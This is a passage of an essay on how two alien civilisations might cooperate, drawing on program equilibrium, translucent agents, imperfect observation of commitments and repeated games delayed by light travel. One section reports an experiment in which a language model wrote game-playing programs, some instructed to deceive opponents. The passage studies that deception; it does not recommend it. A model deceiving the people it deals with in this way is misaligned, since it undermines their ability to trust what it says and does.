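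FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another, although different people designed them on different principles. Oesterheld shows that they also cooperate with a fourth program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program would cooperate in return. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of them. The cooperation among the other four is the best evidence that two civilisations that had never agreed on anything could cooperate just by knowing each other's rules. Their rules could differ, as long as both came from a fairly broad family.

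### How much readable rules make possible

Tennenholtz proved that his method extends to any game. A combination of strategies is the result of some program equilibrium if it gives every player at least as much as that player could be sure of getting if all the others did their worst to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1, because B can hold A to 1 by defecting. Each player submits the same program, which contains everyone's part in the plan and a punishment for each player. If one player submits anything else, the other programs carry out that player's punishment. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it.

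The theorem requires every program to finish running and reach a decision, and to have access to the exact text of the others. Programs may randomise their actions, but each must do so independently.

Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version for two-player games in which each player knows the other's options and payoffs. Commitment is voluntary in their version, so either player can choose an action without committing, and the other player's commitment device cannot respond to which action they chose. Their theorem also covers outcomes that require the players' random choices to be correlated.

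One example is a market with room for one firm. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. When the firms randomise independently, the best equal result is for each to enter with probability 5/9, which gives both about 2.78. If they could toss a coin to decide who enters, each would average 5. They can do the same without a neutral coin if each firm's commitment device supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the part of the sum after the decimal point decides who enters. Neither firm can shift the odds as long as the other chooses its number at random. Two civilisations that wanted the same empty star system could decide who gets it this way, provided that their commitments held.

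Simulation raises two new problems when there are more than two players. A program that simulates two others starts two new chains of simulation, each of which can start two more, and if e, the chance that a chain ends at each step, is small, the chains multiply faster than they end. It is also hard to tell whether a simulated player that defects is cheating or punishing a third player that cheated first. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. Each program uses the stream to decide how many rounds to simulate, then simulates everyone's moves in order, so it can see who defected first. With the shared stream, the programs can sustain any result that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. Without it, they can sustain more results than Oesterheld's original program could, but not all those covered by Tennenholtz's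 theorem.

### Many stable outcomes

The folk theorem predicts very little because it makes almost every tolerable result possible. Mutual defection gives each player 1, so it also meets the theorem's condition. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any pair of actions that was an equilibrium in the original game remains one when programs can read each other. If B submits a program that always defects, no program can get A more than 1, so A has no reason to submit anything other than a program that always defects. The same is true for B if A always defects. Two civilisations could therefore understand each other perfectly and still both defect.

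Exploitation can be stable as well. Suppose both programs contain a plan in which A always cooperates and B defects three times in five. A averages 1.2 and B averages 4.2. If A submits any other program, B's program always defects and A gets at most 1, so A does better by accepting the plan. Reading B's program lets A see that refusing would lower its payoff, but doesn't give it a way to get a better deal.

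The players also need a way to settle on the same plan. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs a lot of coordination to do better than mutual punishment. Both players must name the same result, in the same notation, before either sees the other's choice. FairBot and the simulating program require much less agreement, but each player must still choose a program of this kind instead of one that always defects.

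One reason to expect good choices is that successful programs might spread. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including FairBot with a limited search, and found 21 basic equilibria among them, in three separate groups. In one group everyone cooperates, and in another everyone defects. In the third, players choose among several programs at random, and both cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

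These results suggest that cooperative rules can win when many players meet many times and less successful rules die out. But when two civilisations meet for the first time, each has only one rule, and if both start with "always defect", there is no better rule to spread. A galaxy with thousands of civilisations might be more like the simulations, but only if those with poor rules failed or changed them. That could take a very long time because news travels no faster than light.

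### Language models as readers and judges

Until recently, people had to write and analyse the programs in these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used large language models for both. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and tested whether twelve models could predict if each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive titles, and 84 per cent when they replaced nearly every name in the code with gibberish. The models were less accurate on programs that used chance. Newer models are better than all twelve, so these figures are a lower bound on how well a machine can read a rule.

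The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. Each program could read its opponent's code. After the programs had played ten rounds, each side could inspect the other's program and write a new one. The players did this ten times. The researchers told some players only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Programs examined their opponents' code most in the first contest and much less afterwards. By the end, most were simple variants of tit for tat that relied on the other side's moves. The players had a growing record of each other's behaviour, which strangers at a first contact would not have.

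The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. But when the researchers simulated which types would spread, a population of honest players and a population of deceivers were each stable. In a second game, in which players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, players told only to maximise their payoff drove out the other two types. Readable code did not favour honesty in either game, but the experiments used only one model and three sets of instructions.

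Glass replaced code with plain English and set the game at a first contact in deep space. The stronger of two species has 60 units of some good and can share them equally or take them all. It can read the weaker species' rule before deciding. Each additional unit is worth less than the last, so half the good is worth 3.43 to a species and all of it 4.11. Every rule plays both roles against every other rule, and the total payoffs over both roles form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two species that share get 6.87 each, and two that take get 4.11 each. If only one shares, it gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55.

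Glass compared nine short rules. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair and decided what the stronger side's rule required. A rule called Mirror, which shares with those who would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. The two lowest totals were 48.08 for always sharing and 40.43 for always taking. Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

Mirror is the copying rule written in plain English, so when it meets a copy of itself, the rule is satisfied whether both share or both take. The model acting as judge chose sharing. Glass defends this choice as what the rule's author probably meant, since human readers associate reciprocity with starting out friendly, but attributes it to the judge rather than the rule. In the tournament, one judge with a human idea of reciprocity interpreted every pair of rules and enforced its interpretation. Two civilisations would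 each have to interpret the rules themselves, and if A settled on cooperation and B on defection, A would get 0.

Always taking is an equilibrium in this game too, because nobody gains by sharing with someone who always takes. Glass argues that sensible players would still avoid it. One of the other eight rules never does worse than always taking, whichever rule in the tournament it faces, and sometimes does better. A player who thinks the opponent might use any of the nine should therefore prefer that rule. But this argument depends on which rules are in the tournament. For any rule, somebody could write another that recognises it and treats it unusually well or badly, so no rule is safe against every possible opponent.

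The second and third places went to two rules that both share with reciprocators and take from those who always take, but differ on how to treat those who always share. Cooperation coalition, in second place, takes from them because their generosity helps exploiters succeed. Chivalry, in third, protects them by treating others as those others would treat someone who always shares. When the two rules meet, they take from each other, Chivalry because Cooperation coalition exploits the generous and Cooperation coalition because Chivalry supports them. Each gets 4.11 instead of 6.87. Both rules are conditional, public and intended to support cooperation, and the model applied them as their author intended. A and B could fail to cooperate for the same reason if they differed on how to treat a third civilisation, even if each knew the other's rule completely.

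## How clearly a rule must be seen and checked

The programs in these games can read each other's full text, and each program runs exactly as submitted. People and governments have to judge each other from hints, and civilisations light years apart would have to do the same. Whether hints are enough depends on how often each side misreads the other and how much harm a mistake does.

### Gauthier's translucent agents

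The philosopher David Gauthier compared two types of agent in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser, like Parfit's traveller in the desert, keeps an agreement only when doing so is best for itself at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps an agreement that benefits everyone, provided it expects enough cooperation from the others.

Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, quotes Gauthier's test for when a constrained maximiser cooperates. The maximiser estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates only if it would then get more on average than if nobody cooperated. A straightforward maximiser would defect however likely the others were to cooperate. With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximiser must put the chance that the other side will cooperate above one third, the same threshold as for relying on B's promise in the sequential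 game.

Gauthier then asks which type it is better to be. If everyone could see everyone else's type, constrained maximisers would get 3 from each other and 1 from everybody else, while straightforward maximisers would always get 1. His argument only requires agents to be translucent, which Koons (1994) explains as having a reasonably good chance of identifying each other's type.

To see how reliable recognition must be, we can rescale the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator gives 1, mutual cooperation gives c, mutual defection gives n, and being the lone cooperator gives 0. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind and cooperates.

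A constrained maximiser gets n from most failed meetings. It gains c − n when it meets and recognises another of its kind, which happens with probability rp. It loses n when a straightforward maximiser fools it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Its average is

n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward maximiser also gets n, except when it fools a constrained maximiser and gets 1. Its average is

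n + rq(1 − n).

The first average is higher when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n)).

The first term on the right compares what a successful cheat gains with what two cooperators gain. The second term reflects the danger of meeting cheats and grows as constrained maximisers become rarer. With c = 2/3, n = 1/3 and r = 1/2, the terms are 2 and 1, so p must be more than three times q.

Rescaling the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 to run from 0 to 1 gives c = 0.6 and n = 0.2. If r is one half, p must then be more than 2.5 times q. If the lone cooperator loses a planet and gets −20 instead of 0, p must be more than 12.5 times q. Even if constrained maximisers always recognised each other, cheats would then have to fool them less than 8 per cent of the time for constraint to remain worthwhile.

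The outcome also depends on r, the share of constrained maximisers in the population. With the ordinary payoffs, and with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers if they make up more than a fifth of the population and worse if they make up less. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may therefore apply only to one agent entering a population whose members follow simple rules and do not choose their types strategically. If everyone chooses, r depends on what each expects the others to choose, and a population of straightforward maximisers is stable. For two civilisations, r would be each side's estimate of how likely the other is to be a constrained maximiser, and neither would have a population to base that estimate on.

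Franssen also allows for accidental exploitation, which Gauthier's formula leaves out. A may recognise B as a constrained maximiser while B mistakes A for a cheat. A then cooperates and B defects, although both were willing to cooperate.

### How much detail cooperation needs

Gauthier compares only two types, straightforward and constrained maximisers. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, asks about the types left out. An agent could cooperate with both types, for example, or cooperate with straightforward maximisers and defect against constrained ones. Once such agents exist, a constrained maximiser needs a policy towards them, and each possible policy creates another type.

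Wärneryd proves that no list can contain every possible rule if each rule must specify what to do against every rule on the list. For any such list, we can define a new rule that treats each listed rule in the opposite way to how that rule treats its own copy. The new rule differs from every listed rule in at least one case, so it is not on the list. A game therefore cannot let players see each other's rules perfectly and also allow every logically possible rule. Program games avoid the problem by allowing only rules that a computer program can carry out.

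Cooperation can work with far less information. In one of Wärneryd's examples, each player sees only which of two groups the other's rule belongs to. A rule is friendly if it cooperates with friendly rules, and hostile if it defects against them. If B cooperates with friendly players and defects against hostile ones, A gets 3 by being friendly and 1 by being hostile, so it has reason to be friendly. A needs to know only what B would do to a cooperator, not how B treats hostile players or whether their rules are the same. Wärneryd shows that in any two-player game with finitely many options, groupings like this can support results arbitrarily close to any result that gives each player more than the other could limit it to.

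The example works because a hostile player cannot pass for a friendly one. Wärneryd points out that if players reported their own group, they would have a reason to lie.

### Visible and lasting dispositions

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore rejects the idea that people can reliably see each other's dispositions, calling it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He notes that Charles Darwin rejected the idea that involuntary expressions reveal people's strategies, and that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit.

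The economist Robert Frank had defended the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He argued that emotions such as sympathy make people cooperate even when cheating would benefit them, and that these emotions show in people's faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake. Cooperators can then find each other and avoid cheats. Wärneryd cites Paul Ekman's research on lying as evidence for Frank's view, because liars often give themselves away through facial expressions they can't consciously control.

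Evolution makes such signs hard to sustain. Biologists call a visible mark that identifies cooperators a green beard. If everyone trusted people with green beards, a defector who happened to have one would do better than anybody else and leave more descendants, until the beard no longer identified cooperators. Making the sign difficult for defectors to produce does not solve the problem permanently. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that any mutation that let defectors produce it easily would spread.

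Signs could still be informative if the ability to detect cheats evolved as well. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports the argument in *Passions Within Reason* that effort spent on scrutiny should rise with the harm from meeting cheats. It also describes a possible arms race between reading minds and manipulating them, which Manson and colleagues note could end with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation. But this defence depends on a long shared history of encounters, which two civilisations at first contact would lack.

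A visible disposition is also of little use if its owner drops it when the time comes to act. Binmore reports that slightly more than half of people cooperate when they first play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory. In related games, where players can pay for something that benefits the whole group, about 90 per cent contribute nothing after playing repeatedly with new partners. He thinks beginners follow habits from everyday life, where they meet the same people again. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger took a game of this kind to the Orma of East Africa, her assistants recognised it as *harambee*, the local custom of collecting money for projects such as schools, and the players contributed generously. But Ensminger reports that collections across whole regions were corrupt, so an observer could not safely infer from the game alone that the Orma would cooperate with anyone.

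Gauthier answers the worry that agents will drop their dispositions with an argument that *Two Gauthiers?*, by MacIntosh, summarises in two steps. It is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition because having it is beneficial, and once an agent has it, acting on it is rational too. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) attacks the second step with a story about two castaways who can read each other's dispositions. One makes himself into someone who carries out threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first castaway threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second should refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

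Whichever view is right, A might read B's disposition correctly and still not know whether it can rely on B. B would be most tempted to abandon its rule when following it would do B the most harm, and A may have little evidence of how B behaves under that much pressure.

### Experiments on predicting a partner's choice

In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people could predict whether strangers would cooperate. They had 99 people talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The participants knew that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They could make promises, but nothing enforced them. Each person predicted the choices of the other two, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance. Anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, so this was a fairly demanding test.

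*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three similar studies and pools them with this one and two others. It measures accuracy with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that people predict cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. The three new studies gave ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00, and the pooled ratio for all six was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The researchers left out people who had openly promised to defect, because their partners always believed them.

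Frank, Gilovich and Regan paid $3 for exploiting a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing to a lone cooperator. Divided by three, these are the payoffs in the first example of Gauthier's condition, where p had to be more than three times q. The pooled accuracy is too low to meet that condition. People who trusted 80 per cent of cooperators would also trust about 65 per cent of defectors, so p would be at most 1.24 times q. More suspicious people could achieve a higher p/q, but it can never exceed the pooled odds ratio of 2.19, which is below both 3 and the 2.5 required with the payoffs used here. The odds ratio of 4 in the most successful of the three new studies could meet the threshold of 3, but only among people who trusted fewer than a third of the cooperators they met.

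This comparison is rough because the experiments measured how well people predict single choices, not lasting dispositions. Still, the pooled result suggests that people predict each other's choices better than chance, but not well enough for constrained maximisation to benefit them. Sparks and colleagues also found that people tended to predict too much cooperation, which is the more harmful mistake when a betrayal would be disastrous.

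People were worse at predicting each other's choices when they did not know that a game was coming. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes, then surprised them with a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students correctly predicted how the others had treated them 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance. They expected the other person to do what they had done themselves in 87 per cent of cases. After allowing for that, they expected more cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callous and manipulative traits. An earlier study had linked crossing arms, leaning back and touching the hands or face to selfish play, but these did not predict the students' choices or anyone's guesses about them.

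According to Manson and colleagues, that earlier study by David DeSteno and colleagues also found that strangers predicted each other's choices better after talking face to face than after chatting online. Civilisations exchanging radio messages would be more like the online group, but without the shared human experience that helps people interpret written words.

### When observation is slightly unreliable

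Suppose B binds itself before A moves, and A gets a report on whether B has done so. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a slight chance of error in that report can destroy the advantage of committing first.

For example, suppose B can either bind itself to return A's cooperation or stay free and defect, and A's report of B's choice is wrong one time in a hundred. If A were certain that B would bind itself, A would dismiss a report that B is free as an error and cooperate anyway. But B would then do better by staying free and getting 5, so A cannot be certain that B will bind itself. In the only equilibrium without random choices, B stays free, A defects, and each gets 1, just as if A had no report.

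Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on excluding random choices. If the players may randomise and errors are rare, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example here, B binds itself about 98 per cent of the time. A always cooperates after a report that B is bound, and cooperates 49 per cent of the time after a report that B is free. On average, A gets 2.94 and B gets 2.99. Because B occasionally stays free, A has a reason to take a report that B is free seriously, which gives B a reason to bind itself most of the time.

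The same calculation shows how unreliable the report can become before B's commitment loses its value.

| Chance that the report is wrong | How often B binds itself | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 2.94 | 2.99 |
| 10% | 82% | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| 20% | 67% | 2.00 | 2.71 |
| 30% | 54% | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| More than 33⅓% | No reason to | 1 | 1 |

The limit is one third because B gains less from A's cooperation when it is bound. If A cooperates, B gets 2 more than from mutual defection when bound, and 4 more when free. B therefore has reason to bind itself only if doing so at least doubles the chance that A will cooperate, and a report that is wrong more than a third of the time cannot do that. Below the limit, cooperation declines gradually as errors become more common, and A loses more than B does. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every error rate,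 so a reliable report makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Experienced players seem to use imperfect observations. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. It found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

A cost of observing can cause the same problem as noise. If A is sure that B has bound itself, A has no reason to spend anything on checking, and if A will not check, B has no reason to bind itself. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found that even a small cost of observing the first mover can remove the value of commitment in many standard games. Random choices help here too. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studied contests in which the second player decides how much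 to spend on a more precise signal, and found an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

### Published rules and operating rules

A might receive B's published rule without error and still not know whether B follows it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, identify this as an obstacle to cooperation between programs. Each side has to show that the code it has shared actually governs its behaviour.

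A digital signature is a number that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If B's first message included a public key, A could use it centuries later to confirm that a new message came from someone with the same secret key and that nobody had altered it on the way. This would stop a third party from forging B's rule. But B can sign a rule that it doesn't intend to follow, so a valid signature does not show that B will follow it.

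Inspection can provide better evidence because inspectors can look at the institutions or machines that make B's decisions. They may still miss a second system that B has hidden, and they may learn things that B has good reason to keep secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem of exposing secrets with two countries close to war over a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

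Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war would cost each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 will then accept no less than 0.6, and a weak one no less than 0.2. An offer of 0.6 avoids war and leaves country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to country 1 if country 2 is strong. Country 1 will make the low offer unless it thinks country 2 is more than two-thirds likely to be strong. If it makes the low offer to a strong country 2, they fight, although both would be 0.1 better off if country 1 took 0.3 of the territory and country 2 took 0.7.

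Inspectors could prove that country 2 was strong, but they would also find its weak point, which is in one of two places. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will attack if it knows where the weak point is, but not on a guess. A strong country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out and accept the risk of war. Similarly, inspectors sent to study how B makes decisions might find out how to disable the people or machines that make them.

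Refusing to provide proof can reveal information. If providing proof has no downside and everyone knows that it is available, those with the most favourable facts will prove them. Observers then think less of everyone still silent, so those with the next most favourable facts have a reason to prove theirs too, and so on until almost nobody is silent. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that it can fail if disclosure has drawbacks or if observers are unsure whether the other side can prove anything. A would probably have no idea what B could prove, so it could infer little from B's silence.

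DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Country 2 would use a device that reveals country 2's secrets only if country 1's device commits country 1 to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, country 2 would keep its secrets and respond as harshly as it could. They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable result that gives each player, given what it knows about itself, at least the lowest average payoff the others could force on it. This extends the earlier folk theorems to players with secrets.

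They also give a version for programs, based on Oesterheld's simulating program. Each program has a small probability e of disclosing and cooperating without first checking the others, so a cheat can gain a little. If the highest possible payoff is 5, their formula limits this gain to about 0.10 when e is 0.01 and about 1.17 when e is 0.1.

Conditional disclosure settles what to reveal and to whom, but it assumes that each side can check the other's device and that the facts it discloses are true. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. They also doubt that systems with separate origins could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated, and civilisations with separate origins would find this at least as difficult.

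Sharing a program's full code may also let the other side read secrets directly from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for decisions separate from the code that holds private information. Alternatively, both sides could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other completely and report only what the two devices had decided. If either copy tried to send out anything the other's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

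For civilisations, such a box would remove the delay between questions and answers, since the copies could exchange millions of messages side by side. If A and B were 100 light years apart and the box were halfway between them, each copy would need at least 50 years to arrive and its report another 50 to return. Both sides would also have to trust whoever built the box. Inspecting the copies would establish how they make decisions, but A would still need evidence that B had sent a faithful copy and that B itself was following the same rule.

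## Predicting from past conduct across great distances

B could also leave its rule unstated and keep inspectors out. A would then have to infer that rule from B's past actions, as people and governments usually do with each other. This can support cooperation only if the two deal with each other long enough that what each does now affects how the other treats it later.

### Repeated play and the folk theorem

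In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play. The grim trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. If both players use it, a player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. The punishment is believable because defecting is each player's best reply once each expects the other to keep defecting.

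The punishment deters defection only if players value the future enough. Let d be the value now of one unit in the next round. One unit in every round, starting now, is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d) and defecting is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperating is at least as good when d is one half or more. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, explains that d combines impatience with the chance that the game will end before the next round. If that chance is constant, no round is known to be the last, so the reasoning that leads players to defect from the first round does not apply.

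Many other patterns of play are also stable. Under the folk theorem for repeated games, which resembles the one for program games, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than 1, even if the payoffs are unequal. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

### How light delay weakens punishment

Suppose A and B are L light years apart and continuously send each other useful knowledge. In year 0, A stops sending anything useful. B notices in year L and stops too, but what B has already sent keeps reaching A until year 2L. A therefore gets a payoff of 5 a year for k = 2L years and 1 a year afterwards.

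Let d now be the value of one unit a year away. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d), and defecting is worth

(5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good for A as cheating when dᵏ, the present value of a unit received k years from now, is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. The numerator is the 2 units A gains each year by cheating, and the denominator is the 4 units A loses each year once B's punishment arrives.

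At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a unit loses half its value in about 70 years, so this kind of punishment works for partners up to about 35 light years apart.

| Distance in light years | Years until punishment arrives | Highest discount rate that supports cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (the nearest star to the Sun) | 8.4 | 8.6% |
| 35 | 70 | 1% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 430 | 860 | 0.08% |
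| 3,500 | 7,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 (roughly the width of the galaxy) | 200,000 | 0.00035% |

These rates have to include both impatience and the chance that the dealings end. For a civilisation that cares as much about the distant future as about today, the condition is that the relationship has at least an even chance of lasting until the punishment arrives. Across 100,000 light years, the chance that the relationship ends in any one year would have to be below about one in 290,000.

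In *SETI and Altruism* (Centauri Dreams, 2020), the science writer Keith Cooper doubts that a civilisation would spend heavily on messages when any return might take centuries or millennia. The calculation supports his doubt if other civilisations are about as impatient as humans, but not if they are patient enough and expect to last.

The model also assumes that A's defection is unmistakable as soon as its light reaches B, that B then punishes for ever, and that A knows B will. It further assumes that neither side can destroy the other and that the payoffs and discount rates never change, although centuries of technical progress could change both. The result is sensitive to how well each side can manage alone. If mutual defection yielded 2.5 a year instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and the range at a discount rate of 1 per cent would fall from 35 light years to 11.

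### Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger is only one way to respond to a defection. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes two computer tournaments he ran, with the payoffs used here, to learn which strategies do well against many others. Each program could use the moves so far but not its opponent's code.

The first tournament had 14 entries from game theorists, plus a program that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 moves, so constant mutual cooperation would have earned each player 600 points a game and constant mutual defection 200. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504. The top eight programs never defected first, except perhaps in the last few moves, and averaged between 472 and 504. The highest average among the other programs was 401.

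One losing entry, Joss, played tit for tat but had a 10 per cent chance of defecting after the other player cooperated. In one game against tit for tat, Joss defected without provocation on move 6, and the two then took turns retaliating. A second unprovoked defection, on move 25, led both to defect for the rest of the game. Joss finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236.

The second tournament had 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants had all received Axelrod's analysis of the first. Tit for tat won again. Of the top fifteen programs, fourteen were never the first to defect. A more forgiving program, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first tournament but came twenty-fourth in the second, where some entrants had designed programs to exploit forgiveness.

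Axelrod attributes part of tit for tat's success in his tournaments to its clarity. Other players could easily recognise the rule and see that their best reply was to cooperate. Some programs were so complicated that they looked random, which gave opponents no reason to cooperate with them. This supports the view that predictability helps cooperation, but the players learned each other's rules during the game. Axelrod found only a few cases in which knowing an opponent's rule beforehand would have let a player do much better than tit for tat.

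Learning the rule during play lowered a player's score only slightly, because it took just a few bad moves out of 200. Two civilisations 100 light years apart would need about 20,000 years to play 200 rounds in which each responded to the other's last move, so knowing the rule beforehand would help them much more.

Tit for tat also punishes too lightly to work at the distances calculated for grim trigger. A could defect for 2L years, cooperate for the next 2L years while B's retaliation arrived, and then start again. It would gain 2 a year in the first period and lose 3 a year in the second. The threat deters A only if 3dᵏ is at least 2, so dᵏ must be at least two thirds. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the range is about 20 light years, compared with 35 for grim trigger.

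Like Schelling, Axelrod recommends dividing large exchanges into small steps. Between stars, this does not make punishment arrive any sooner. If A and B make a thousand small exchanges a year instead of one large one, A can still cheat on all of them for 2L years before B's response reaches it. B could respond sooner if it had a probe near A that could stop deliveries.

### Errors and newer strategies

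Axelrod also reran the first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread any given move. Players defected more, but tit for tat still won. A single misreading could start a long exchange of retaliation, which a later misreading could end.

Over a long enough game, however, two copies of tit for tat that each make occasional random mistakes end up spending equal time in each of the four possible outcomes. Each averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, no matter how rare the mistakes are.

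Under generous tit for tat, a player reduces this problem by forgiving some defections at random. If B forgives a share f of defections, A gains 2 by defecting once and loses an average of 3(1 − f) when B responds. If A does not discount the future, B can therefore forgive up to a third of defections without letting A gain by defecting. Light delay reduces the present value of A's loss to 3(1 − f)dᵏ. At 100 light years and a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, B can forgive no more than about 19 per cent. Greater distance lowers this limit and also makes misunderstandings take longer to clear up.

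Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two players using it defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1993 that it did well in simulations. But with the payoffs used here, a deliberate defection gains 2 at once and loses 2 in the next round. Defecting is therefore profitable if future payoffs are discounted at all, and more profitable if the loss comes centuries later.

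In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that extort an unequal share of the benefits. One of them makes its user's average gain above mutual defection three times as large as the opponent's. An opponent who always cooperates gets about 1.91 a round and the extorter about 3.73. The opponent does better by cooperating than by defecting throughout, so it has reason to accept. Axelrod had similarly argued that the most profitable reputation is that of a bully who defects as often as the other side will tolerate and never forgives a defection. A may therefore predict B's conduct well and have to accept poor terms as a result.

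### Repeated games in the laboratory

People respond to the prospect of future rounds, but less reliably than the theory might suggest. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. Each game had a fixed chance of continuing after every round, which served as d. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it could not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 53 and 17 per cent.

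Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance that a game would continue to another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent increased first-round cooperation by only 13 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 points in their fifteenth. Two civilisations making contact for the first time would be more like players in their first game.

Fear of the other player's strategy explains much of the remaining failure. Suppose A believes that B uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. If D is the value now of a unit one round later, A should start by cooperating when

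p ≥ (1 − D)/(3D − 1).

For civilisations 100 light years apart, the 200 years before punishment arrives can stand for one round.

| A's discount rate | Value now of a unit 200 years away | Required confidence that B uses grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 12% |
| 0.2% | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.3% | 0.55 | 70% |
| 0.35% | 0.50 | Even certainty is barely enough |

The less patient a civilisation is, the stronger the evidence it needs about a stranger's rule before it risks cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where the confidence required to cooperate was low.

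Large populations can also discourage cheating, because a cheat may lose partners it has not yet dealt with. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of this effect and emphasises that they depend on what each agent can learn about the others and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

### One record, many rules

Even a complete record of B's conduct may not reveal the rule B follows. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that if two players always cooperate, an observer cannot tell whether they are using grim trigger or would cooperate whatever happened. The difference matters to A because A could exploit an unconditional cooperator but not a player that punishes defection. A would need to see somebody defect against B to learn how B responds.

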